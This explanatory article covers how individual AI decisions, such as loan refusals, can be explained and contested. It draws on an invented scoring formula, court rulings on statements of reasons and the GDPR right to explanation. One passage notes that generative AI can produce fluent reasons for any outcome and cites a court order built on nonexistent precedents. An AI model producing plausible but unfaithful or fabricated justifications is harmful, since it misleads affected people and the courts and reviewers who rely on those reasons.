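# Explaining individual AI decisions so that people can challenge them

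## What a person needs in order to challenge one AI decision

Banks, public agencies and online platforms use AI systems to make decisions about individual people, or to prepare decisions that an employee then signs. A system may score a loan application, flag a benefit claim for investigation or select an account for suspension. Some of these decisions are wrong, often for simple reasons such as an outdated record. People have long been able to complain to a bank or appeal an official's decision. An AI system makes this harder because the employee who answers the complaint may not know why the system produced its output.

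The *affected person* is the one whose loan, benefit or account is at stake. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the AI system, such as a bank, and the *provider* is the company that built it. A *reviewer* is whoever checks the decision, before it takes effect or after a challenge. A *per-decision explanation* gives the reasons for one particular output or decision. A bank's web page stating that it considers income and payment history is not a per-decision explanation, because it is the same for every applicant and nobody could use it to find a mistake in one file.

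### A loan refusal

An example invented for illustration will serve from here on. A lender scores each application with this formula and approves it at 300 points or more:

Score = 300 + 4 × income in thousands of euros − 3 × debt-to-income percentage − 40 × missed payments + 2 × months at current address

The debt-to-income percentage is the share of income that goes to repaying debts. No real lender uses this formula, and real scoring models usually have more inputs and a more complicated mathematical form.

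The applicant has an income of 30,000 euros, a debt-to-income ratio of 40%, one missed payment on file and ten months at her current address. Her score is 300 + 120 − 120 − 40 + 20 = 280, and the lender refuses the loan. But the missed payment belongs to another person with the same name, and without it she would score 320 and get the loan.

The arithmetic is correct and the formula works as the lender intended, so someone who checks only the formula and the score will find no fault.

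### From the data to the remedy

Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, set out what a procedure for challenging an algorithmic decision must contain. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) summarises their model as a sequence: the decision, notice of it, notice that the person can contest it, an explanation, a way to lodge the objection, and a review. Someone also has to decide beforehand what can be challenged, who can challenge it, who is accountable and what type of review applies. The table follows the loan through a slightly longer sequence, which starts inside the lender and ends with the remedy.

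| Step | What happens to the loan application | Who holds which information |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The lender combines the applicant's own entries with a payment history from a credit register | The lender and the register hold the payment history; the applicant knows what she typed in |
| Model output | The formula yields 280 | The lender holds the inputs and the score; the provider knows how it built the model |
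| Human sign-off | A credit officer confirms the refusal | Only the lender knows what the officer looked at |
| Notice | The lender writes that it has refused the loan and that she may object | The applicant learns the outcome and her right to object |
| Request for reasons | She asks why, and the lender answers | She learns of the missed payment, if the answer includes it |
| Challenge | She replies that the payment is not hers | She now knows something that the lender does not |
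| Review | A second officer compares the register entry with her identity papers | The reviewer needs the entry, her evidence and the formula together |
| Remedy | The lender removes the entry, reruns the formula, gets 320 and approves | The applicant needs the new result, and the register needs the correction |

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) describes how a lender gets data from the applicant, its own databases, and outside sources such as public records and court judgments. Mistakes can enter at any of these points, such as when a public record belongs to someone else with the same name. The applicant would easily recognise such a mistake, but she typically knows only the features she entered herself. For errors of this kind, *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026)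 recommends that the lender ask the applicant to confirm the record it has on file, which is simpler than any explanation technique.

Whether a person gets an answer to their request depends partly on the law. For automated creditworthiness checks, the EU's new consumer credit directive gives consumers a right to human intervention, including an explanation and a review, according to Mondaq's *Consumer Credit Directive II*. Austria's version took effect on 20 November 2026 (Handelsverband, *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie*, 2026). Spain was late, and in October Brussels gave it two months to update its credit rules (Qué!, *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar la normativa de créditos*, 2026).

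A person can have a legal right to challenge a decision and still lack several of the things listed in the table. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual barriers as insufficient notice, opaque explanations and unclear routes of appeal. A loan applicant who does not know that she may object will not ask for reasons, however good the lender's reasons would have been. If she gets the reasons but has nowhere to send an objection, the explanation remains what the paper calls "passive information".

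In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes, giving each a scenario in which an algorithm had flagged them for illegal holiday letting. The interviewees wanted help understanding the decision, support in challenging it and clarity about who was responsible. The loan applicant may need the same, especially if the lender stands by its refusal and she has to take her challenge elsewhere. For that stage, the Council of the EU's text of the credit directive requires member states to ensure access to "adequate, prompt and effective" dispute resolution outside the courts.

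### Justification, recourse and contesting

The lender could give the applicant several truthful explanations of its decision, but most would not help her. Huang and Grote sort explanations by their purpose.

*Justification* concerns the use of the model as a whole. The lender might show that its formula has predicted repayment well across thousands of past customers and performs about equally for men and women. Experts have to produce that evidence, and the public is entitled to know that it exists. It does not settle an individual case. A model that is right about 95 applicants in 100 is wrong about the other five, and the applicant wants to know whether she is one of them. (The word has another use in this literature. Yurrita and colleagues call it a justification when someone shows that a decision conforms to a norm, and an explanation when someone makes clear how the decision came about.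 In that sense a single refusal can have a justification too.)

*Recourse* means accepting the decision and changing one's circumstances to get a different one next time. The lender could tell the applicant that ten more months at her address would add 20 points and bring her score to exactly 300. Such advice often comes from a counterfactual explanation, which states which changes to the input would have changed the decision. Here the advice is correct but bad for her, because she would wait most of a year for a loan she should have had at once, and the namesake's missed payment would stay on her file.

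*Contesting* means asking for a past decision to be reviewed and reversed because it is wrong, unlawful or unfair. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish this from seeking recourse. A rejected loan applicant who seeks recourse trusts that the refusal was correct and that she would not have repaid the loan, while one who contests maintains that she would have repaid it and looks for evidence. To contest the refusal, she needs to see the inputs she cannot change, or should not have to change, which advice on recourse leaves out.

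Contesting a decision also changes the relationship between applicant and lender. Huang and Grote call recourse cooperative because the applicant accepts the decision as unproblematic and assumes that the advice accurately reflects the model. They call contesting adversarial. A lender that helps an applicant find its mistake may lose trust or face a liability claim, so it has some reason not to reveal the mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues start by assuming that the lender wants to lend to everyone who will repay, so a wrongful refusal works against the lender's own aim, though they grant that interests diverge in many real settings. Both descriptions fit the loan. The lender has lost a good customer but doesn't know it, and finding out would take staff time on every complaint, including baseless ones. An applicant would be unwise to rely on the lender to uncover the namesake out of self-interest.

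### How much evidence a challenge needs

Huang and Grote set two standards for the information a person brings. Under the *triggering standard*, the information is enough to start a review or further investigation because it shows a serious possibility of error. Under the *overturn standard*, the information is enough to reverse the original decision. They base their definition of contestability on the triggering standard. They add that what counts as compelling depends on the legal framework or social practice, so a complaints desk and a court may apply different thresholds.

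The applicant meets the triggering standard once she can write that her file shows a missed payment and that she has never missed one. To write this, she needs to know little more than that the entry exists.

Overturning the refusal requires proof of two further facts. The first is that the entry belongs to somebody else, which a mismatched date of birth might establish. The second is that the loan would have been approved without the entry, which somebody has to check by rerunning the formula. If a different applicant had the same false entry and a score of 250, removing the entry would raise her score only to 290, which is still below the cutoff. She could claim a corrected file, but the error would not entitle her to a loan.

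Sources disagree about who should have the burden of proof. According to Huang and Grote, the affected person has to detect the error in her own case, while developers and deployers have to show that the model is reliable in general. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* argues that the system's operator should have to demonstrate that the decision was fair and complied with the relevant norms. The two standards suggest that the applicant should raise a specific doubt and the lender, which has the register entry and the formula, should then resolve it. If the lender demanded enough evidence to overturn the decision before it opened a review, it would be asking her for documents in its own files.

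### Faithful, intelligible and in time

An explanation may not help a person challenge a decision if it is unfaithful, unintelligible or late. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which the explanation reports what actually produced the output. *Intelligibility* is how well the recipient can understand it and act on it. *Timeliness* is whether it arrives while a challenge can still change the outcome or limit the harm.

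Suppose the lender writes to the applicant on the day of the refusal that it turned her down because she has a fixed-term employment contract. The letter is timely and intelligible, but it is not faithful, because the formula has no term for the type of contract. If she sent proof that her contract is in fact permanent, her score would stay at 280, and the missed payment would never come up. She would be arguing about the wrong thing, and she couldn't tell that from the letter.

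But accuracy does not make up for a lack of the other qualities. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes from the legal scholars Edwards and Veale the point that an attribution, a figure for how much each input affected the output, can be accurate and still explain nothing of value to someone who cannot use it to challenge the decision or get an error corrected.

Improving one quality can also worsen another. Yurrita, Draws and Balayn found tensions between information overload and understanding, and between human involvement and timely decisions. A complete printout of the lender's file would be faithful, but a reader might miss the one line that matters. A careful officer takes longer than a formula. Moreira and colleagues point out that some systems operate faster than people can react, so nobody can challenge their decisions in real time.

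### Challenging the human sign-off

A credit officer confirmed the refusal before the letter went out, but that confirmation is not a reliable safeguard. The officer may have clicked to confirm after seeing only the number 280 and the word "refuse" on a screen. Even an officer who opened the file would have found a missed payment under the applicant's name and had no obvious reason to doubt it.

Huang and Grote analyze only fully automated decisions because a challenge is more complicated when a human has the final say. An officer may have misused a sound score or compensated for a bad one. The applicant therefore has to understand both how the system produced the score and how the officer used it.

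Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as summarized in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), requires that the human overseer of a high-risk system be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias (the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily), interpret the output correctly, and override it or stop the system. Under Article 26, the deployer has to give the task to competent, trained staff with sufficient authority. An officer can have all of these abilities and powers and still not have used them on the file being challenged. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that a person who has to click "approve" on every decision doesn't become an overseer by clicking without genuine judgment.

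Ride-hailing drivers for Uber and Ola Cabs challenged algorithmic decisions that included fines and dismissals, and Uber replied that its staff had reviewed them. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records that the court rejected this defence in April 2023. The court found that the reviews were not much more than "a purely symbolic act" (quoted in Turner, 2023), and therefore classed the decision-making as solely automated. The right to contest in the EU's general data protection law applies only to solely automated decisions, so the drivers could have lost that right if the court had accepted Uber's account of the reviews.

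Which files the lender shows its officers matters as much as how carefully they review them. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, makes this point about oversight in general, although it did not test how well reviewers perform. Suppose the lender reasonably decided that close cases deserve a second look, and sent its officers only the files with scores within ten points of the threshold. The applicant's score of 280 would fall outside that band, and no one would see her file until she complained. *Beyond accuracy* recommends that providers and deployers record who justifies an assessment, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action. With such a record, the applicant could at least find out whether anyone had reviewed her file.

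## What courts require of a statement of reasons

Courts had to decide how much an official must tell a person whose benefit, home or job is at stake long before anyone automated such decisions. A *statement of reasons* is a decision-maker's grounds for a decision, given in a form that an appeal body or court can examine. Most of the leading rulings concern public bodies, so they do not bind a private lender that refuses a loan. They are still the best-tested account of what reasons are for, and judges in several countries have since applied the same ideas to algorithms.

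### Why the law asks for reasons

A duty to give reasons affects the decision-maker first. An officer who has to name a ground for refusing a loan must look for one in the file, and may find none. Once the applicant has the reasons, she can judge whether an objection is worth making and what it should say. An appeal body can then check the stated ground rather than only the outcome. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) caution in *Accountability of AI Under the Law* that having to explain a decision can make it worse as well as better, and that people are notoriously inaccurate when they explain their own decisions afterwards.

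The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in his 1995 article "Giving Reasons", and again in his book *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009), that giving a reason also commits the giver in later cases. A reason is almost always broader than the decision it supports. Someone who says he is carrying an umbrella because rain is forecast implies that he carries one whenever rain is forecast. A doctor who prescribes a statin because the patient has high cholesterol accepts a reason to prescribe it to every similar patient, though other reasons may outweigh it. Schauer compares giving a reason to making a promise, because other people may fairly rely on it. The giver is therefore committed to following it next time unless there is a good reason not to.

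If the lender tells the applicant that a missed payment counted against her, it commits itself to counting missed payments against everybody. The formula in the example does this by taking off 40 points for each one. If the lender had approved someone else with the same income, debts, address history and missed payment, the applicant could argue that it didn't take its own reason seriously. Schauer makes that criticism of the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), on deeds that barred buyers by race. The Court reasoned that private discrimination becomes state action whenever a court enforces it, but in later cases it was unwilling to accept what that reasoning implied.

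Giving a reason commits decision-makers to following it in later cases, so they have a motive to be vague. A court that states a broad reason gives up some freedom in cases it cannot yet foresee, and Schauer thinks a judge who says little may be careful rather than lazy. A lender has the same motive to write "your credit profile" instead of "one missed payment in March", because the vague phrase commits it to almost nothing. The applicant, however, cannot check a reason that vague.

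Schauer also acknowledges that the reasons judges give often don't describe how they reached the result. The Legal Realists, a school of American legal thinkers, held that a judge senses the right outcome and then looks for rules to support it. Schauer concludes that many judicial opinions, maybe most, are not fully candid. The legal system can tolerate some lack of candor because a published reason constrains even an insincere judge, who has to defend it on appeal and will hear it quoted in the next case.

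### Reasons before and after a decision

Twenty New Yorkers who had lost their welfare payments, or were about to, sued because officials had given them no notice or hearing. One of them, Juan DeJesus, had lost his payments for refusing treatment for drug addiction, though he said he did not use drugs. After the suits began, the city started sending recipients a letter that stated its reasons. Recipients then had seven days to ask a higher official for a review. They could send that official a written statement but could not appear in person.

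The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that welfare recipients must have "timely and adequate notice detailing the reasons" before their payments stop, and a chance to confront witnesses and argue their case orally. The Court accepted the content of New York City's notice because, together with a conversation with the caseworker, it told recipients the legal and factual basis for the city's doubts about their eligibility. After the hearing, the decision-maker should state the reasons and indicate the evidence relied on, but need not write a full legal opinion. Justice Black objected in dissent that the government would have to keep paying money it did not owe until the hearing was over. The majority accepted that cost because a person wrongly cut off might have nothing to live on while waiting.

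The Court therefore asked for reasons both before and after the hearing. The notice lets the recipient prepare an answer, and the later statement shows that the official based the decision on the rules and the evidence from the hearing. The loan applicant would need both. The lender's refusal letter should name the missed payment, and its reply to her objection should say why it does or doesn't believe that the payment is hers, rather than repeat the first letter.

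George Eldridge relied on *Goldberg* to claim a hearing before his disability benefits were stopped. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected his claim in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). It weighed the person's interest, the risk of error under the existing procedure together with the likely value of an extra safeguard, and the government's interest, including cost. Disability benefits were not based on financial need, and the disputes depended mostly on written medical reports. Eldridge had also received reasons and a chance to reply in writing.

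The same weighing can be applied to the loan by treating the lender as a public agency. Being refused a loan is a smaller loss than losing welfare payments, so the case for an oral hearing is weaker. But showing the applicant the register entry would burden the lender very little, and she is the person most likely to see that it is wrong. The case for disclosing the entry is therefore much stronger than the case for a hearing.

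### The grounds given at the time

A decision-maker whose reasons turn out to be bad will often look for better ones. The leading American ruling on this began with the reorganisation of a utility company. The company's managers bought 12,407 of its 159,269 preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator, was considering successive plans. The Commission found that the managers had committed no fraud and had paid a fair price, but it still required them to give up those shares at cost plus 4% interest, while other holders would get stock in the new company. It said it was applying the duties that courts already impose on people in positions of trust.

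The U.S. Supreme Court found in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943) that courts had imposed no such duty. The Commission then argued that its long experience of reorganisations justified a strict rule, because managers control the timing of the process. That may have been a good argument, but the Commission had not based its order on it. The Court held that it must judge an agency's order on the grounds the record shows the agency acted on, and it sent the case back. It said it was not requiring any particular form or "artistic refinement".

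Stack (2007), in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, points out that this rule is unusual. An appeal court may uphold a lower court that reached the right result for the wrong reason, and the Supreme Court regularly upholds statutes on grounds that Congress never stated. The Court explained in 1943 that an appeal court can supply a missing point of law itself, but it cannot make a policy judgment that Congress entrusted to an agency and the agency has not made.

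Winning on this ground may not bring a better outcome. The Commission reconsidered the case and still refused to treat the managers' shares like everyone else's, this time on grounds of its own. The U.S. Supreme Court sided with it in 1947. Likewise, a loan applicant who proved that the lender's stated reason was false might simply be refused again for a different reason, though she would at least know the new reason and could contest it.

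The English Court of Appeal reached a similar rule in November 1995 in a housing case, *Regina v Westminster City Council Ex Parte Ermakov*. A man who had moved from Greece applied for emergency housing. The council wrote to Greece to corroborate his account, got no reply and refused him as intentionally homeless. Once the case was in court, an officer swore that the true reason was that the applicant had accommodation available in Greece. The court would not let the council substitute this reason for the original one. Later evidence may correct a transcription error or clarify an obscure phrase, but its function should generally be "elucidation not fundamental alteration".

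In the loan example, that would allow the lender to correct the month of the missed payment in its letter from March to May, to match the register, but not to drop the missed payment and rely on the applicant's employment contract instead.

The *Ermakov* distinction is also useful for a *post-hoc explanation*, which is computed after the output by probing a model that gives no explanation of its own. Its timing alone should not rule it out. It elucidates the decision if it recovers what the model actually did with this applicant's data. But if it only produces a plausible account that fits the output, the lender is doing what the council's officer did, perhaps without knowing it. To tell the difference, a court would need evidence that the explanation is faithful to the model.

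### How much the reasons must say

The fullest English summary of what reasons must contain comes from a planning dispute. Mrs Porter, a 62-year-old Gypsy woman in serious ill health, lived in a mobile home without planning permission on land she owned in the protected Green Belt. A planning inspector granted her personal permission to stay, finding that her circumstances clearly outweighed the environmental harm. The Court of Appeal quashed the decision because it wanted "a much fuller analysis".

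In *South Bucks v Porter* (2004) the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, disagreed. It held that reasons must be intelligible and adequate. They must let the reader understand why the official decided as he did and what he concluded on the "principal important controversial issues", including how he resolved any issue of law or fact. They can be brief and need not mention every consideration. The inspector had described Porter's illness, her fear of permanent housing, the lack of another site and the danger to her medical treatment. The Lords accepted that others might have decided differently, but found it clear why he had decided as he did.

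The Lords also required the challenger to show that the poor reasons caused substantial prejudice. They followed an earlier planning case, which gave typical examples of such prejudice: the reasons leave real doubt about whether the decision was lawful, or a refused developer cannot tell whether a different application might succeed. The second example resembles recourse, so under English planning law, reasons should help a developer reapply as well as challenge the refusal.

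The main disputed issues depend on what the parties have argued, and the loan applicant has argued nothing when the refusal letter arrives. Whether the missed payment was hers becomes the main issue only once she objects. After that, a reply could discuss her income and debts at length and still be inadequate if it didn't address whether the payment was hers.

Canada's courts look more closely at the reasoning. Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to parents who turned out to be Russian spies living under false names. The registrar of citizenship cancelled his certificate, deciding that an exception for the children of foreign governments' employees applied to him. In *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada made reasonableness the starting point for reviewing nearly all administrative decisions. It found this decision unreasonable because the registrar had not addressed strong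 legal arguments that the exception covered only the families of people with diplomatic immunity.

caselaw.ninja's *Reasonableness Review* collects the paragraphs in which the judges explain the standard. It is not enough that someone could justify the outcome. Where the law requires reasons, the decision-maker has to justify the outcome through those reasons, to the people it affects. A reviewing court must be able to follow a line of analysis from the evidence to the conclusion without meeting a fatal flaw, though it should not go on a "treasure hunt for error". Reasons that repeat the statute, summarise the arguments and then announce a result will rarely do. Nor may the reviewing court repair them. According to Daly, in *One Year of Vavilov*, the majority told courts not to fashion reasons of their own to "buttress" a decision. Two of the judges did not accept this, and Administrative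 Law Matters' *The Vavilov Framework II* sees it as a move away from the tolerance that the court had shown towards defective reasons some years before.

In *Pepa v. Canada* (2025), an immigration case, the Supreme Court of Canada applied the standard again. Mondaq's *Don't just do it—justify it* reports that the decision failed partly because the tribunal had not justified why the precedents it relied on applied to the facts of the case. Automated systems can fail in a similar way. A model learns from past cases, and a letter saying that applicants "like you" tend to default does not show that this applicant resembles them in the relevant respect.

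Doshi-Velez and colleagues tried to turn these legal demands into something a computer scientist could build. They say an explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases came out differently. They found this generally feasible for AI systems, though sometimes burdensome, and recommended holding these systems to the standard people already meet. For the loan, the answer to the second question is that the applicant would have scored 320 without the missed payment.

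But all three questions concern the effect of inputs on the output. In *South Bucks* the Lords also required the decision-maker to disclose how he resolved a disputed fact. The lender's formula uses the register's entry without checking it, so it never resolves a disputed fact. However well the lender explains its model, somebody still has to decide whose payment it was and say why.

### Algorithms in court

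The school district in Houston, Texas, rated teachers partly by a score that a private company, SAS, computed from their pupils' test results. Teachers could lose their jobs over low scores, but SAS kept its method secret. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. The judge did not think SAS had to disclose its trade secret. If a secret score is incompatible with due process, the remedy is for the district to stop basing dismissals on it.

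Idaho used a budget tool to set how much adults with developmental disabilities could spend on care. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a federal court first barred the state from cutting people's budgets without adequate notice of the reasons. In 2016 the court held that the tool violated due process because the state had built it on unreliable data. An accurate explanation of the tool would have helped people challenge it, but could not have made the cuts lawful.

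The Wisconsin Supreme Court was more permissive in *State v. Loomis* (2016). A sentencing judge had considered a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial program, and Eric Loomis could not see how the program weighed his answers. The court allowed judges to use such scores, with written warnings about their limits, as long as the score did not determine the sentence and the judge gave independent grounds for it. It noted that Loomis could check whether the answers and public records used for the score were accurate.

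With only the inputs, the loan applicant could trigger a review, but she would need the formula's weights and threshold to show that the error caused the denial. The Houston teachers won their argument about this kind of missing information, but it did not decide Loomis's case, partly because a judge had given reasons apart from the score.

Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, required considerably more in ruling 2270/2019, which concerned teachers whom an algorithm had assigned to posts far from home with no visible regard for their preferences. The court welcomed automation for routine, high-volume decisions, but treated the algorithm as an administrative rule expressed in mathematical form. People must therefore be able to find out who made it, how it reaches a decision, what it prioritises and which data it uses, and a judge must be able to review all of this. Nobody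 had been able to explain the assignments in those terms, and the court ruled for the teachers.

In EU law, Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights includes the administration's duty to give reasons for its decisions. It is addressed to the EU's own institutions and bodies, so neither a national tax office nor a private lender falls directly under it. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with opaque models in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19, 2022), a case about screening air passengers for links to terrorism and serious crime. The directive in question allows screening against criteria fixed in advance. The Court held that this excludes self-learning systems that can change their criteria or weights without human intervention. It added that with an opaque system it might be impossible to say why a passenger had matched, which could deprive that passenger of an effective remedy in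 court. The ruling interprets one directive and does not ban such models generally. (The Court's later judgments on credit scoring, *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet*, belong to data protection law.)

Generative AI raises a newer problem, because it can write fluent reasons for any result. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals set aside a trial court's order in a divorce case because the order relied on two precedents that do not exist. One side's lawyer had drafted the order, apparently with AI, and the judge had signed it. In ruling T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed a judgment that quoted ChatGPT's answers about an autistic child's medical fees. It found no breach of due process, because the judge had reached and reasoned the decision before consulting the chatbot. The text might have looked much the same if the chatbot had supplied reasons for a result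 that the judge could not otherwise support.

### Four tests, and decisions that need no reasons

These rulings yield four tests. The table gives, for each of them, a letter with which the lender would fail it.

| What adequate reasons must do | A letter that fails |
|---|---|
| Give the actual grounds | "You have insufficient savings", although the formula has no term for savings |
| Address the main disputed points | "We have considered your comments and stand by our decision", after she has denied that the payment is hers |
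| Show the link from the facts to the rule | "Your file contains a missed payment", without the points it cost or the score she needed |
| Permit review | "Our system declined your application", when the lender has kept neither the inputs nor the version of the formula |

A letter can be short and still meet the courts' requirements. The lender could write that she scored 280 and needed 300, that a missed payment reported by the credit register lowered her score by 40 points, and that the lender had compared the register's date of birth with her identity papers. If the dates matched, the lender could properly maintain the refusal. In the example they would not match, and an officer who had to write about the comparison would probably discover the mistake.

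Jurisdictions differ most in what their courts do when the reasons given are bad. An American court normally sends the decision back to the agency. English courts may refuse a remedy if the outcome would have been the same anyway, and since 2015 a statute has generally required them to refuse one if that is highly likely. An applicant in England could therefore lose even though the stated reason was wrong, if their corrected score would still fall below the threshold.

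Some decisions need no reasons. England has no general common-law duty to give them, although statutes and fairness often require it. Schauer points out that juries give none, that trial judges rule on objections with a single word, and that the US Supreme Court does not explain why it declines thousands of cases a year. Doshi-Velez and colleagues add no-fault divorce, some national security decisions, and strict liability, under which a customer injured by a badly designed product can win compensation whatever the manufacturer's reasons for the design. This suggests that compensation could sometimes replace reasons where an AI system is too opaque to explain. Compensation alone would not be enough for the loan applicant, who also needs the false entry removed.

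Private decisions are often in a similar position unless a specific statute applies. Doshi-Velez and colleagues explain that in an ordinary American lawsuit, the person complaining must present some evidence of a mistake before the other side has to explain its decision. The loan applicant could not do that, because her only evidence is the entry in the lender's file, which she might never learn about unless the lender had to give reasons.

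## The European right to an explanation

In the European Union, a lender that refuses a loan often owes the applicant an explanation, and up to three laws can require one. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers all personal data. The AI Act covers particular uses of AI, and the new Consumer Credit Directive covers loans to consumers. Legal scholars argued for years over whether the GDPR entitles people to an explanation of an individual decision or only to a description of the system behind it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled most of that argument in February 2025, in a dispute over a mobile phone contract.

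### What the GDPR provides

The GDPR places its duties on the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. In the loan example, the lender is a controller, and so is the credit register for its own records.

Articles 13 and 14 list what a controller must tell people when it obtains their data from them or from somebody else. Article 15 lets people ask for information later. All three use the same words to require the controller to disclose that it makes automated decisions and to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the decisions' significance and envisaged consequences for the person.

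Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented to it. A controller that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and "contest the decision". A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards.

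These articles do not contain the word "explanation", but Recital 71 lists a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards for automated decisions. Recitals are numbered paragraphs that precede the binding text of a law and set out its purpose. Courts use them to interpret the law, but a recital cannot create a right by itself.

The applicant also has simpler rights, which may be enough if a record is mistaken. Article 15 entitles her to a copy of the data that the lender or the register holds about her, whether or not the decision was automated. Article 16 entitles her to have inaccurate data corrected. She could find the namesake's missed payment and get it removed. But the copy would not show how the lender had weighed that entry, and if there were several hundred entries, she might not know which ones had mattered.

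### The dispute over one missing word

Goodman and Flaxman (2016) started the debate with *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*. They expected the GDPR to give people a right to ask why an algorithm made a particular decision about them. In their view, an adequate explanation would at least show how the inputs relate to the prediction, so that someone could tell which features matter most or whether belonging to a minority makes a loan less likely. They warned that neural networks would be hard to explain in this way.

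Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) replied in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They argued that the GDPR guarantees an explanation of how a system works in general, but not of an individual decision. They based part of their argument on the drafting history. The European Parliament had wanted a right to explanation in the binding text, but the final compromise left it in the recital, which suggests that lawmakers chose not to make it binding.

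Wachter and colleagues also based their argument on timing. A controller has to provide the information in Articles 13 and 14 when it obtains the data, which is normally before it has decided anything. At that point it can only describe the system. Article 15 uses the same words, including "envisaged consequences", which refers to the future, so they concluded that it also requires only a description of the system. They did not welcome this result, and recommended adding an explicit right to explanation to Article 22.

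Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, answered that identical words can require different information at different times. An applicant who asks after a refusal needs different information than a customer reading a privacy notice. They argued that information is meaningful if it lets a person exercise her rights, including the right to contest a decision. They also doubted that explaining the system can be separated from explaining the decision. Many models always give the same output for the same input, so anyone with a complete description of such a model and the applicant's data can work out her result.

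That last argument works well for the loan formula. With the formula and her file, the applicant can calculate 280 on paper and see what each item contributed. With a model that has thousands of parameters, she could in principle reproduce the refusal and still not know what caused it. Selbst and Powles argue more persuasively about the purpose of an explanation than about the distinction.

Kaminski (2019) argued in *The Right to Explanation, Explained* that Article 22 implies some form of explanation, even though it doesn't use the word, because a right to contest a decision is worth little to someone who doesn't know the grounds for it. She also thought that her opponents dismissed the recitals too quickly. National regulators had issued joint guidelines saying that controllers should find simple ways to tell people the rationale for a decision or the criteria behind it. Companies follow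 such guidelines in practice because the same regulators can fine them.

In *Slave to the Algorithm?*, Edwards and Veale (2017) asked whether winning this argument would help anyone. Most people lack the time and expertise to use an explanation, they argued, so a right to one may offer only the appearance of a remedy, a problem they called the "transparency fallacy". They put more hope in measures that do not depend on individual complaints, such as impact assessments and certification. Their criticism applies to some errors more than others. An explanation would help the loan applicant because the mistake is in her own file and she is best placed to recognise it. It would not help much if the formula's points for months at the current address put people who move often for work at a disadvantage, because no single refusal letter would reveal that pattern.

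### When the score is the decision

The right not to be subject to an automated decision raises the question of who made the decision. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay loans and sells the scores to banks. One bank refused a loan to a person identified in court papers as OQ. SCHUFA disclosed OQ's score and outlined its method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It argued that it had made no decision because the bank had refused the loan.

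In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU rejected that defence. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated individual decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when entering into, performing or ending a contract (the order's wording, as reproduced by the law firm Michalsons). The German court had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse consumer loans.

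The Court wanted to close a gap between the two companies. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could demand the logic from the bank, which did not know it, but SCHUFA, which did, would have no duty to provide it. Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duties under Article 22 now fall on the credit agency as well as the lender. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, which binds a controller even if nobody invokes it.

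In the loan example, the credit register supplied a missed payment but no score, so this ruling would not make the register a decision-maker. The lender calculated the score itself and then had an officer sign. If its officers nearly always follow the score, the applicant could argue by analogy that the real decision was made at 280 points. The analogy is reasonable but not certain to succeed, because the Court was dealing with a score that passed from one company to another. (What counts as human involvement is a separate problem, and a later section takes it up.)

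### A contract for ten euros a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a 10-euro-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was good, so the refusal was hard to understand, and she complained to the Austrian data protection authority.

The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) reports that an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had infringed the GDPR. The company had neither given CK meaningful information about the logic of its automated credit assessment nor adequately explained why it couldn't. The ruling was final, but it did not specify what the company had to do to comply. According to Inventa's *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring*, the city of Vienna was responsible for enforcing the ruling, and Dun & Bradstreet had provided only limited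 explanations. CK took the matter to the Vienna Administrative Court, which decided in February 2022 to ask the CJEU what Article 15 requires. The CJEU answered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

The Court held that a person may require the controller to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach a specific result, such as a credit profile. The passage, quoted by the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen, also requires the explanation to be concise, intelligible and easily accessible. She must be able to understand which of her data the controller used and how.

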